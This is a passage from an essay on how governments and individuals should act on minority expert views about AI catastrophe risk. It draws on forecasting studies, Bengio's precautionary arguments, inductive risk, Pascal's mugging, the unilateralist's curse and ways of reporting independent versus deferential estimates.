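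Discussion hadn't helped much either. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates said this was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk.

For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because when people you trust change their minds, it suggests they have learned something. Relying on peers in this way is also a reason to investigate the evidence directly, since the group's view may not change at all if everyone is waiting for someone else to change theirs first.

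The groups were much closer about the longer term. The median probability that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. The gap between the groups' estimates is therefore less likely to change a decision about a measure whose benefits last for centuries, such as a durable international institution, than about one that helps only before 2100.

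An investigation can also change how much weight you give each side. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This might mean the sceptics haven't heard the best arguments and deserve less deference. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its safety, so the survey can't show that learning the arguments would change the sceptics' minds. The sceptics in the 2023 project spent weeks reading the arguments and still ended with an estimate of 0.12%.

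A government that postponed a measure until METR had an answer would go without the measure's protection in the meantime, and could expect about 95% of the disagreement to remain afterward.

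## Whether high stakes justify acting on a minority view

Yoshua Bengio thinks a government that can't wait for the experts to agree can act without knowing who is right. In April 2026 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nobody could guarantee that AI companies' current safety methods would fail, but that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad is not acceptable". He had given the same 1% rule in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. In between, Fortune (2026) reported in January that his own research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". Since he kept the rule as he grew more hopeful, someone who thinks he is far too gloomy about AI could still accept it.

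High stakes can lower the amount of evidence people need before they act on a minority view, and they can make even a small probability that the view is right enough to justify acting. People often confuse these two claims with each other and with the false claim that high stakes make the view more probable.

### What the stakes can change

If Ruth learns that a school bus crosses the bridge every morning, she should think a collapse would be much worse than she had supposed. But the steel is no weaker, so her estimate of the chance of a collapse should stay the same. (If the county inspects the bridge more often because of the bus, the estimate might even fall.)

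The stakes should change how sure she needs to be before she calls the bridge safe. Philosophers use "inductive risk" to mean the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argues that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

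If selling a poisonous batch of a drug would be 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one, the manufacturer should sell a batch only if it is more than 99.9% likely to be safe. If selling faulty buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, the threshold is only 80%. Rudner wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously considered the question.

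In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas agrees with the philosopher Carl Hempel that values can't count as evidence for a hypothesis, but that people need them to weigh the possible errors. Her examples are studies of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so researchers must decide how large a difference between the dosed and undosed animals to treat as real. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. An experiment that raises a false alarm 5% of the time might miss a real effect 36% of the time. Cutting the false alarms to 1% without using more animals would mean missing the same effect 63% of the time.

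Douglas attributes to Richard Jeffrey and others the objection that scientists can leave this choice to whoever uses their results and report only how probable the hypothesis is. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. This reply isn't convincing, because Ruth can say 25% without claiming that 25% is certainly right. She also has a good reason to keep the school bus out of her estimate. If she raises the number because of the bus, and the council then allows for the bus when it decides what to do, they will have counted the possible harm to the children twice.

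Douglas's better reply is that researchers also take inductive risks when they choose a method or decide whether to trust doubtful data, and that the people who use the results never see those choices. Ruth can't keep every such judgement out of her 70%, but she can say that she treated the doubtful readings as corrosion to be on the safe side.

Bengio applies the same reasoning to AI in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Because the stakes are so high, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. People need less evidence to take a precaution, especially one with few downsides. Someone who starts from the sceptics' 0.12% chance of an AI catastrophe might support a halt once that chance reaches 30%, and tests once it reaches 1%. To support a halt, they would need evidence about 360 times as likely if a catastrophe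 is coming as if it isn't. To support tests, they would need evidence about eight times as likely.

### When a small probability is enough

People insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Airlines train pilots to handle engine failures, although a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 hours of flight. Neither precaution requires believing that the accident will happen.

In his earlier *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio suggests averaging the expected loss over a range of probabilities, such as the answers to a poll of experts. This can give a minority a large influence on the result. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 50%, the average is 5.1%, nearly all of it due to the tenth expert. A government could think this expert is probably wrong and still adopt every measure that would be worthwhile at a 5% chance of catastrophe.

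But the government would be acting on its all-things-considered credence, in which the tenth expert has the same weight as each of the others. If it acted on that expert's impression instead, it would also impose the halt, which a 5.1% risk doesn't justify. High stakes can therefore be a reason to act because of a minority view, but they are no reason to act as if the view were true. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds would give only 0.2%.)

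### What precaution adds

Bengio also appeals to the precautionary principle, which comes in weaker and stronger forms. Under a weaker form, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, countries shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Anyone who compares expected costs and benefits would agree, since that comparison doesn't require certainty.

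Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the risky thing. Bengio asked for a rule like this in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), under which AI developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. Such a rule adds to an expected value calculation by settling what happens while nobody knows the probability, and by making the developers, who know most about their own systems, pay to find out.

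High stakes don't settle how much risk is acceptable. GZERO Media describes Bengio as arguing that precaution is justified because he and Yann LeCun, a much less worried AI researcher who shared the same Turing Award, agree that the danger is possible. But almost anything is possible, so a usable rule needs a numerical limit. If the limit is Bengio's 1%, the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% falls below it, but a sceptic who moves partway towards the worried group's estimate may end up above it. The government still has to decide whom to trust and how much.

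A regulator also has to decide whether the limit applies to each AI system or to all of them together. If it allowed twenty systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18%. Regulators can also be too strict. *Practical Values and Uncertainty*, a paper on how regulators use science, argues that they have to decide in each case whether too little regulation or too much would be the more acceptable error. The burden of proof should fall on developers only if too little regulation would be much worse.

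### Pascal's mugging

If large stakes can make up for a small probability, it seems that anyone could justify anything by naming large enough stakes. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger offers to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will do this. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, and the money in the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

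Deferring to other people wouldn't protect Pascal from the mugger. Even if everyone else thinks the mugger is lying, Pascal will still give his claim some tiny weight, and the mugger can always promise more. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*, where he worried that an AI that took such probabilities seriously would base its decisions on minute differences between them.

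Nobody has a fully satisfying solution. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the problem affects expected value theory and every other "reckless" theory, meaning any theory on which a large enough prize can make up for any fall in probability. "Timid" theories, which deny this, also have serious problems, because they can require giving up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has published a defence of sometimes rounding very small probabilities down to zero, on the grounds that our evidence isn't fine enough to tell them apart.

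Bengio replies that the probability of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny. He cites a survey from December 2023 in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. This answers the charge only if the researchers are roughly right, and the sceptics' figure is 0.12%. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, two philosophers who defend longtermism, note that cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. At that rate, 0.12% is about the risk of cycling 42,000 miles, and people don't regard wearing a helmet to reduce the risks of cycling as a case of Pascal's mugging.

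Some people put the risk as low as one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is still 8,000 expected deaths. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save 800 lives on average, so at $1 million a life it would be worth up to $800 million. That would pay for a lot of testing, but not for a long halt to AI development. So Bengio's reply supports cheap measures even on very sceptical estimates, but it doesn't show that expensive ones are justified.

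The reply is weaker if the stakes include everyone who might live in the distant future. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell has argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, David Thorstad (2025) objects that people often assume the 1% instead of arguing for it. The largest estimates of what is at stake rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, according to which the risk to humanity is very high now, will fall by a factor of ten thousand or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad thinks a claim with so many parts could deserve a probability far below 1%.

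He compares this to assigning a probability to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. That would be terrible, but he would put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yetter-Chappell replied that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works, and that the carol scenario is much less credible than the time of perils. Both have a point, because the size of the stakes determines how small a probability would still matter, but not what the probability is. Someone who says "surely there's at least a 1% chance" only because so much is at stake is again treating stakes as evidence.

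### When caution is also dangerous

Stopping or slowing AI has downsides too. Bengio accepts that AI could bring great medical and economic benefits, and that a rational decision has to weigh them against the risks. He thinks it may be worth finding a cure for cancer a bit later if the delay makes AI safer.

Whether he is right again depends on the probability. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, and a one-year halt would halve the chance that it kills all 8 billion people. If that chance is 5% without the halt, halting saves 200 million lives on average, while 10 million people die whom AI would have saved. If the chance is 0.12%, halting saves only 4.8 million, so it does more harm than good. The lives saved and lost are equal when the chance is 0.25%.

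A halt could also be dangerous, because somebody would have to enforce it, and whoever decides who may use the world's largest computers will gain a great deal of power. In his speech at the UN, Bengio listed the concentration of power as one of three global threats from AI, alongside deliberate misuse and loss of control. If a halt lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by two, and the dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction, the halt would have no net expected benefit.

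The people who worry most about dictatorship may also be in a minority, and they can make the same argument from high stakes. So can those who fear that China will lead in AI if democracies slow down. Bengio answers that a rogue AI wouldn't respect borders, and that countries can invest in safety without giving up research on capabilities. If both sides can point to a catastrophe, the decision has to rest on arguments like these about which outcomes are likely and how to prevent them.

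### The temptation to find the right number

A minority view that would justify drastic action can attract people who already want the action. Nobody will be able to check their estimates for decades, and a small increase may be enough to push an estimate past a low threshold. Someone whose honest estimate is 0.01% might say "1%" because people seldom use smaller numbers in conversation, and that multiplies the expected loss by a hundred.

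People who want to go ahead have the same problem. Bengio thinks the risks are so uncertain that developers find it easy to convince themselves they will solve the safety problem in time. He also points out that many people who want to speed up AI development stand to make money from it.

In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he describes what changed his mind. He already knew some of the arguments about AI safety, but didn't take them seriously until he thought about his children and grandchild, who might not have a life in 10 or 20 years. High stakes are a good reason to pay attention. His fear may have made him look again at the arguments, as Violet's answer made Ash check her work, though a critic could say he treated the fear itself as evidence. The important question is whether he would find those arguments convincing if he had nobody to fear for.

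It helps to write down a probability before working out what it would justify, or to let somebody else calculate the threshold for acting. People can also test their argument on a minority view they dislike. If they wouldn't let an opponent halt an industry over an unsupported 1% chance of disaster, they need better support for their own 1% estimate.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful people with good motives can do harm if each of them acts on their own judgement. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, imagine a group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

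If each of N people independently has a chance q of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If five people can each act alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to act, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will. With twenty people the chance is 64%, even if each is wrong only 5% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

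Condorcet's theorem doesn't help here, because the most enthusiastic person decides instead of the majority. If the group of five voted and everyone respected the result, they would wrongly go ahead less than 1% of the time.

The problem is worst when people act on their independent impressions. Suppose an act would do one unit of harm, and five people estimate its value with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one unit. Each has a 16% chance of thinking the act is good, so if they act on their impressions, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them does it. The chance falls to about 6% if each person gives their own estimate a weight of ¼ and the group's average a weight of ¾, and to 1.3% if they all adopt the average. Deference helps because it moves the highest estimate towards the others.

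People who can't consult each other can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. Someone thinking of acting alone should ask what it would mean if they were the most optimistic of everyone who could act. It would suggest that they had overestimated the benefits. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, where estimates are typically off by 1, each person should act only if they estimate the value at 0.54 or more when two people could act, or at about 1 or more when four could.

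Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. People can do this by changing their beliefs or just by following a rule, such as accepting a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for following a rule is "comply in action, defy in thought". The principle goes further than Aird's advice to act on one's all-things-considered belief, because someone following it may have to hold back even if that belief favours acting.

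The unilateralist's curse applies to AI companies as well as to people who fear AI. If five companies can each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will build it. A company that is unusually confident in its safety methods should ask why its rivals have held back.

### When holding back is the mistake

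The same formula applies when any one person can prevent something good. In Norse mythology, Hel agreed to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but he had to stay because the giantess Thökk refused. If a good treaty needs the approval of twenty countries, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 64% chance of failing. A government with a minority view should be as reluctant to block such a treaty as to act alone.

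Conformity can also give the wrong answer if the wrong people have a vote. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the other officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include outsiders, such as the American public, who might have wanted to know. The same question comes up with AI, because a mistake by the few companies that can build the most advanced systems would also hurt people outside those companies. Bengio writes that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all".

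Acting alone is valuable when the act is good. If each of five people has a 60% chance of recognising that it is good, at least one will act 99% of the time, whereas a majority vote would approve the act only 68% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, emphasises their admission that the historical record doesn't clearly support conformity. Conformity would have required Galileo, for example, to stop promoting the theory that the earth goes round the sun.

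Bostrom and colleagues offer several explanations. People may remember the successes better than the failures, or humanity may have been lucky. Or people in the past may have been so afraid to defy authority that their fear partly offset the curse. If that fear is still common, removing the curse without reducing the fear could make things worse. None of these explanations makes it safe to act alone when one mistake could be permanent, because later successes couldn't make up for it.

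### What a person may do about a minority view

How much agreement someone should seek before acting depends on whether they can undo the act, who is harmed if it is a mistake, and whether other people can stop it.

| Act | Can it be undone? | Who pays for a mistake | Can others stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning people | Usually, unless it reveals a dangerous secret | The speaker, and listeners who worry for nothing | They can ignore it |
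| Doing research | Usually, unless the results are dangerous | The researcher and funders | Funders can refuse |
| Refusing a job | Often | Mostly the worker | The employer can hire someone else |
| Lobbying | Yes, until the law changes | Everyone, if it succeeds | Legislators can vote no |
| Imposing a policy | Sometimes not | Everyone | Often not |

Warning people requires less agreement than other ways of acting on a minority view, because it lets them judge the view for themselves. Someone who accepts the principle of conformity can still speak out, do research and lobby, because these are ways to change the majority's mind. A warning like the one about HIV is an exception, because the information itself is dangerous.

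Refusing a job is mostly a private decision, so making it on one's own impression does less harm. In September 2026, RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* reported that workers had resigned from major AI companies with warnings about threats to human life. Most of the loss was theirs, but their colleagues may also lose something, because fewer people will raise objections inside a company once its most worried employees leave. A worker who wants to reduce the risk, and not just avoid contributing to it, should therefore go by an all-things-considered estimate of whether resigning will help.

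Someone who lobbies for a law can argue from a minority view, but should say that it is one. The legislators should compare their own all-things-considered credence with the threshold for passing the law, and count the dangers of both the law and AI. If they accept the strong precautionary principle, they can require developers to prove that their systems are safe. That doesn't entitle a private citizen who thinks a system is unsafe to sabotage it.

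Imposing a policy requires more agreement than other ways of acting on a minority view. A president who could halt AI development by decree should act on the 5% estimate she reaches after deferring to others, rather than her independent impression of 20%. She should also ask why other leaders with the same power haven't used it. High stakes make this more important, because a mistaken halt could also do great and lasting harm.

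In an emergency there may be no time to ask anyone. If Ruth saw a crack widening under the bridge as the school bus approached, she should stop the traffic, even if most specialists would probably think the crack harmless. If they were right, the children would be late for school, and the specialists could reopen the bridge that afternoon.

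## Whether keeping two beliefs distorts shared deliberation

Ruth can stop the traffic on her own, but only the council can close the bridge for good, and the councillors depend on what people tell them. Under the standard proposal, she tells them that she gets 70% from the records and that this isn't her final estimate. Critics doubt that she can tell her two numbers apart, suspect she will use whichever one suits her, and object to her arguing for a figure she doesn't believe. Others would rather she had never worked out her final estimate of 25%, because they think discussing whom to trust crowds out discussion of bridges.

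### Whether the two numbers stay apart

In the discussion of Clarke's post about AI timelines, one reader recommended keeping impressions separate from all-things-considered estimates, but warned that they "bleed into each other over time". According to another comment, this can happen when someone tells you that AI is a certain number of years away for technical reasons. You may think you are weighing the reasons when you are only adopting the date. The reasons you hear are also filtered, since people who expect AI soon may not mention the arguments against it. Ruth had the same problem when the specialist telephoned about the repair, because she could judge only the argument he gave her.

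A number can influence people even when they try to ignore it. *How To Avoid Anchors And Get Truly Independent Advice* describes a study of more than 800 requests for advice. In 30 to 40% of them, the asker included their own idea, as in "Are four credit cards too many?" In experiments with nearly 7,000 participants, the same researchers found that such numbers swayed the advisers' answers. People who asked six advisers how tall a building was got less accurate answers if they mentioned their own guess. In four other experiments, people moved their estimates towards advice that the experimenters had told them was useless. So if a councillor wants Ruth's impression, he should ask for it before mentioning the specialists.

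Courts also rely on people's ability to set evidence aside. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. They found that evidence the jurors should have ignored still affected their verdicts, and that a judge's instruction to ignore it didn't remove the effect. Some jurors overcorrect, trying so hard to be fair that they lean towards the defendant, according to *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?*

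It seems to matter why the jurors are supposed to ignore something. *Effective?* (2019), a blog post about juries, quotes a 1997 finding by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers that jurors disregarded evidence when the judge excluded it as unreliable, but not when it was excluded on a legal technicality. Perhaps jurors are unwilling to ignore what they think is true. If so, Ruth will have trouble, because she has to set aside opinions she considers very good evidence.

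However, a juror who ignores a confession may have to acquit someone who seems guilty, whereas Ruth can give the specialists their full weight in her second number. She therefore has less reason to let them influence the first. Experimenters could easily test whether giving a second number helps by showing everyone an expert's figure, asking half for an impression alone and half for both numbers, and seeing whose impressions moved further towards the expert.

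Defending an independent impression can also change a person's all-things-considered belief. David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger published evidence in 2020 that people who have to defend a position tend to become more convinced of it and worse at noticing its flaws. If Ruth argues for 70% at enough meetings, her all-things-considered credence may gradually rise from 25% even though she has learned nothing new about the bridge.

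Separating the two beliefs imperfectly is still much better than not separating them. Suppose the specialists' 10% has lowered Ruth's impression from 70% to 60% without her noticing. A councillor who gives that impression a weight of ¼ will arrive at 22.5% instead of 25%, which is much closer than the 14% he would get from her all-things-considered credence. The error is more serious when he consults many engineers, because the specialists' figure shifts all their impressions in the same direction.

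The best protection is to form an impression before hearing anyone else's, as Ruth did. Few people can do this with AI, because most hear a famous researcher's forecast long before they study the arguments. They can at least tell listeners that they heard the forecast first, so that listeners know the impression may be partly second-hand.

### Choosing the convenient number

Suppose Max, a financial commentator, has an independent impression of 80% that a certain bank will fail next year, but an all-things-considered credence of 30%. He can tell a journalist "80%" and make the headline. If an economist challenges him, he can retreat to 30% and explain that the higher figure was only his impression. At the end of the year, he can cite whichever number makes him look more accurate.

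Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower scores are better.

| Max's forecast | Score if the bank fails | Score if it survives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impression, 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| All-things-considered credence, 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If Max can choose between his two numbers after the outcome is known, he will score either 0.04 or 0.09. If he makes many forecasts like this and the events happen 30% of the time, as his all-things-considered credence implies, he will average 0.075. He would average 0.21 if he had to stick to 0.3, and 0.46 if he had to stick to 0.8. To average 0.075 while committing to a number beforehand, a forecaster would have to give the right answer about 92% of the time and be 92% confident in each answer.

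Max should therefore have to say in advance what each number is for. To judge how far they can rely on his word alone, people should score the 0.3, because it is his best estimate and the one he would bet on. They should score his impression, the 0.8, separately, as Grace proposed.

With enough forecasts, the two records also show whether Max defers too much. Suppose that for each of twenty banks, his impression is an 80% chance of failure, economists say 10%, and his all-things-considered credence is 30%. If eight of the banks fail, his impressions have an average Brier score of 0.40 and his all-things-considered credences 0.25. Lower scores are better, so he was right to defer. But he deferred slightly too much. He gave his own impression a weight of 2/7, and a weight of 3/7 would have produced a forecast of 40% for each bank and a score of 0.24.

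A single bank's outcome is much weaker evidence about which forecast is better. If the bank fails, Max's impression will look brilliant and his deference foolish, but he gave failure a 30% chance. His impression would be the better forecast in the long run only if such banks failed more than 55% of the time.

Other people can also choose which of a speaker's two estimates to repeat, as Yudkowsky and Soares did when they quoted only the higher of Hinton's. Max can make this harder by always giving both numbers in the same sentence, though a journalist can still quote only part of it.

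### Asserting what one doesn't believe

People who argue at a meeting don't always say whether a claim is their independent impression or their all-things-considered belief. Ruth may tell the council that the bridge will probably have to close, which is her own impression, although all things considered she thinks it probably won't. In most conversations that would be dishonest. Philosophers have debated whether it is acceptable in academic work, where people often defend claims that most of their colleagues reject.

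Alexandra Plakias argues in *Publishing without belief* (2019) that philosophers do nothing wrong when they publish arguments for claims they don't believe, even if they never mention their doubts. In one of her cases, an author finds a good reply to some objections to a theory and calls the article a defence of it, but still finds the theory implausible for other reasons. A rule against this would favour philosophers who ignore disagreement, because those who take it seriously would seldom be sure enough of anything to publish it.

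Fleisher accepted this for claims meant to start a debate, but not for claims that readers are supposed to take on trust. In Fleisher's example, Nelson writes an encyclopedia article about papers he has hardly read, and doesn't believe much of what he writes. Plakias (2022), in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, replied that Nelson's mistake was skipping the reading. She added that the same claim can play both roles, since an expert may dispute a sentence in an encyclopedia that a student simply believes.

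Similarly, Ruth's 70% starts an argument when she gives it to the specialists, but it serves as evidence for her neighbour, who may sell his house because of it.

Plakias also argues that readers don't need to trust an author's beliefs. Journals often send papers to reviewers without the author's name, so reviewers must be able to judge an argument without knowing who made it or whether that person believes it. This is a good defence of papers, which set out their evidence, but not of a bare probability. If Ruth says "70%" without giving her reasons, her listeners can judge the estimate only by how reliable they think she is.

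Sarıhan (2022), in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don’t Believe*, objects that authors usually have reasons for their doubts, and that hiding good reasons means withholding evidence. In one example, a philosopher who opposes torture thinks a popular objection to it fails. She publishes an article called "A Defence of Interrogation by Torture" and leaves out the better objections, partly because including them would make the article harder to publish. Sarıhan is less concerned about authors who doubt every disputed claim in philosophy because philosophers disagree so much. Their doubts aren't specific to the claim being defended, and these authors can mention them in a footnote.

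Ruth's doubts are more specific, since they come from a disagreement about this bridge. She should mention the disagreement because, although it isn't evidence about the steel, it matters a great deal to how far the councillors should rely on her.

In *Defending Philosophy in the Face of Systematic Disagreement*, Goldberg explains how people can sincerely assert what they don't believe. On his account, sincerity means having the attitude that your listeners are entitled to expect from you. Someone who asks you the way to the Empire State Building will rely on your answer, so you should know it. But when philosophers debate a long-disputed question, both sides understand that nobody is in a position to know the answer. To be sincere, a speaker then only has to regard the view as defensible and be ready to defend it.

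Goldberg thinks that this normally involves thinking the view is more likely true than false, though he wonders in a footnote whether it can be reasonable to defend a view that is unlikely to be true. Ruth's case depends on that possibility, since she gives the bridge only a 25% chance of closing.

*Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors* (Dang and Bright, 2021) uses an example from physics. Between 1907 and 1912, William Henry Bragg argued in a series of papers that X-rays and gamma rays were made of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. He knew that the evidence as a whole favoured waves. In a 1910 letter to another physicist, he called his theory only the best model that anyone could devise at present, and said he didn't want to be dogmatic about it.

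The theory was false, but Bragg's defense of it was useful. His main critic, Charles Barkla, had got conflicting results, and physicists eventually worked out that the two men had been producing X-rays of different energies. Both later won Nobel Prizes. Dang and Bright argue that if scientists could publish only what they believed, many of them would have to stay ignorant of how often findings like theirs turn out to be wrong.

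Dang and Bright suggest a different rule, under which scientists may put forward a conclusion if they would be justified in believing it based on their own properly conducted study and the earlier work their field expects them to know. This is close to reporting an independent impression, because both involve judging what part of one's evidence supports while setting the rest aside. But Dang and Bright intend the rule only for scientists addressing other scientists, and they hold reports for governments to a different standard.

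### Whether a label is enough

Papers that scientists write for each other also reach the public. In Nautilus, a science magazine, Dang and Bright noted that people debating pandemic policy would draw on hundreds of studies, some of which found that masks were effective and some that masks alone were not enough. Many readers would expect the researchers at least to believe their own results. *Against Publishing Without Belief* (Basu 2024) compares publishing claims one doesn't believe to fake news, because academics and journalists are both under pressure to publish.

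Ruth can answer the charge of insincerity by labeling her estimate. "I get 70% from the records" is true, and she believes it. But an honest label may not be very helpful. Sarıhan imagines reviewing a persuasive article against pandemic lockdowns and finding a footnote at the end in which the author admits to not believing its main claim. The reviewer would want to know why. Ruth can make her label more helpful by adding that she hasn't found out what the specialists think she missed.

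Some of Plakias's critics, including Wesley Buckwalter, think that authors can avoid the problem by claiming only as much as they believe. Plakias replies that cautious claims get less attention than bold ones. Ruth's view will also get less attention if she labels her impression as an impression while everyone else states theirs as fact. A chairman could remove this disadvantage by asking each speaker for two numbers, one for their independent impression and one for their all-things-considered belief.

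Plakias also describes people who doubt themselves more than their evidence. Rayna, a careful but insecure student, publishes a chapter of her dissertation because her adviser suggests it. The argument is correct, but the critical replies destroy what confidence she had, and she goes on defending it mainly to keep her job. Reporting exactly how confident she is wouldn't solve her problem, because she is a bad judge of her own reliability. Distinguishing the two beliefs would help her a little, because she could set aside her critics' disagreement when forming her independent impression, but she would still have the self-doubt she started with.

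### Whether talk of deference does the damage

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky argues against "modest epistemology", his term for settling questions by comparing oneself with other people instead of examining the subject. He thinks it is better to ask whether anyone had the ability and the incentive to get the answer right. An amateur shouldn't expect to beat the stock market, because people who notice a mispriced share can get rich by correcting the mistake. But Yudkowsky sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Its officials had little to gain personally from getting the policy right, and nobody outside the bank could make a fortune by fixing it.

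Yudkowsky's other well-known example is his wife's severe winter depression, which an ordinary light box didn't cure. He couldn't find any research on using far more light, so he put up more than a hundred LED bulbs in their home, which seemed to work. He thinks a modest person would have assumed that doctors would already have tried it if it were any good. In his view, people are often modest because they fear failure or resent those who claim more than their status allows. They then don't test their ideas, so they never learn when their judgement is good.

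But a modest person could also have bought the bulbs. If they cost $600 and a cure was worth $20,000 to the couple, a 3% chance of success would have been enough. Yudkowsky's test is also compatible with deference, because asking whether the Bank of Japan had good incentives is a sensible way to decide how much weight its opinion deserves, and he was partly relying on other economists. His remaining complaint is that modest people seldom get as far as such calculations. That may be true, but two successes don't show it, because people are less likely to put their failures in a book. Rereading the book led Hanson to reconsider the subject in *On Disagreement, Again*, where he took a "mixed intermediate" position.

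Ngo is more concerned about what deference does to groups. He fears cycles in which everyone defers to opinions that others also formed by deferring. People are already prone to groupthink, and he thinks arguments for modesty make it worse. This is one of his reasons for combining plans instead of beliefs. If people stopped calculating and discussing all-things-considered credences, they would spend more time developing their own worldviews, which others could then use.

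Such a cycle might start when a surveyor tells Priya, a councillor, that a tunnel has a 40% chance of flooding. Owen gets the figure from Priya, and Carla gets it from Owen. Then the surveyor calls Priya to say that he was looking at the wrong tunnel. She asks Owen and Carla what they think, and when both say 40%, she decides that the figure must have been about right. None of them now has any reason to believe it, but they may go on believing it for as long as they consult each other.

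Lewis answers such worries by saying that the distinction gives people the benefits of both approaches, because they can defer in what they believe and still argue from their impressions. If Priya and the others had kept their impressions separate from their beliefs, Owen would have told her that he had no impression of the tunnel and was just repeating her number, and she would have known that his agreement gave her no new evidence. Deference leads to the cycle only when people hide it or forget it.

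This works only if people make the distinction in practice, and most people who state a p(doom) don't say whether it is their independent impression or their all-things-considered belief. So Ngo is right to worry about groups whose members exchange all-things-considered credences without labelling them. But if nobody worked out such a credence, no one could tell Ruth's neighbour what to expect for his house.

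### How official assessments record dissent

Governments usually ask a panel instead of one engineer. The panel must combine its members' opinions into a single document, and in doing so can easily lose the information an outsider needs.

About a hundred experts contributed to the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which Bengio chaired. They acknowledge in it that they disagree on many questions. On whether humanity might lose control of AI, they write that some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it only modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so serious.

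An outsider learns from this that there is no consensus to defer to, but not how many experts hold each view. Suppose ninety of a hundred experts put a risk at 1% and the other ten put it at 60%. The average is about 7%. If ten put it at 1% and ninety at 60%, the average would be about 54%. "Some consider it implausible and some consider it likely" would accurately describe both panels.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rates the strength of the evidence for a finding separately from how well the evidence and the experts agree. In 2013 it gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It gave no best estimate, explaining in a footnote that different lines of evidence pointed to different values. By 2021 the evidence had improved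 enough for a best estimate of 3°C. Outsiders could learn from the footnote what the disagreement was about, and so what kind of research might end it, but not which scientists favoured which value. Someone who reads an IPCC report and then asks one of its authors for a second opinion may count that author's view twice.

The US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees help it decide whether to approve new drugs. After a public discussion, the members vote simultaneously, so that nobody can follow an early voter. Each member then states and explains their vote for the record, so outsiders can see who dissented and why. But the members have already spent a day listening to each other, so their votes are closer to all-things-considered beliefs than to independent impressions.

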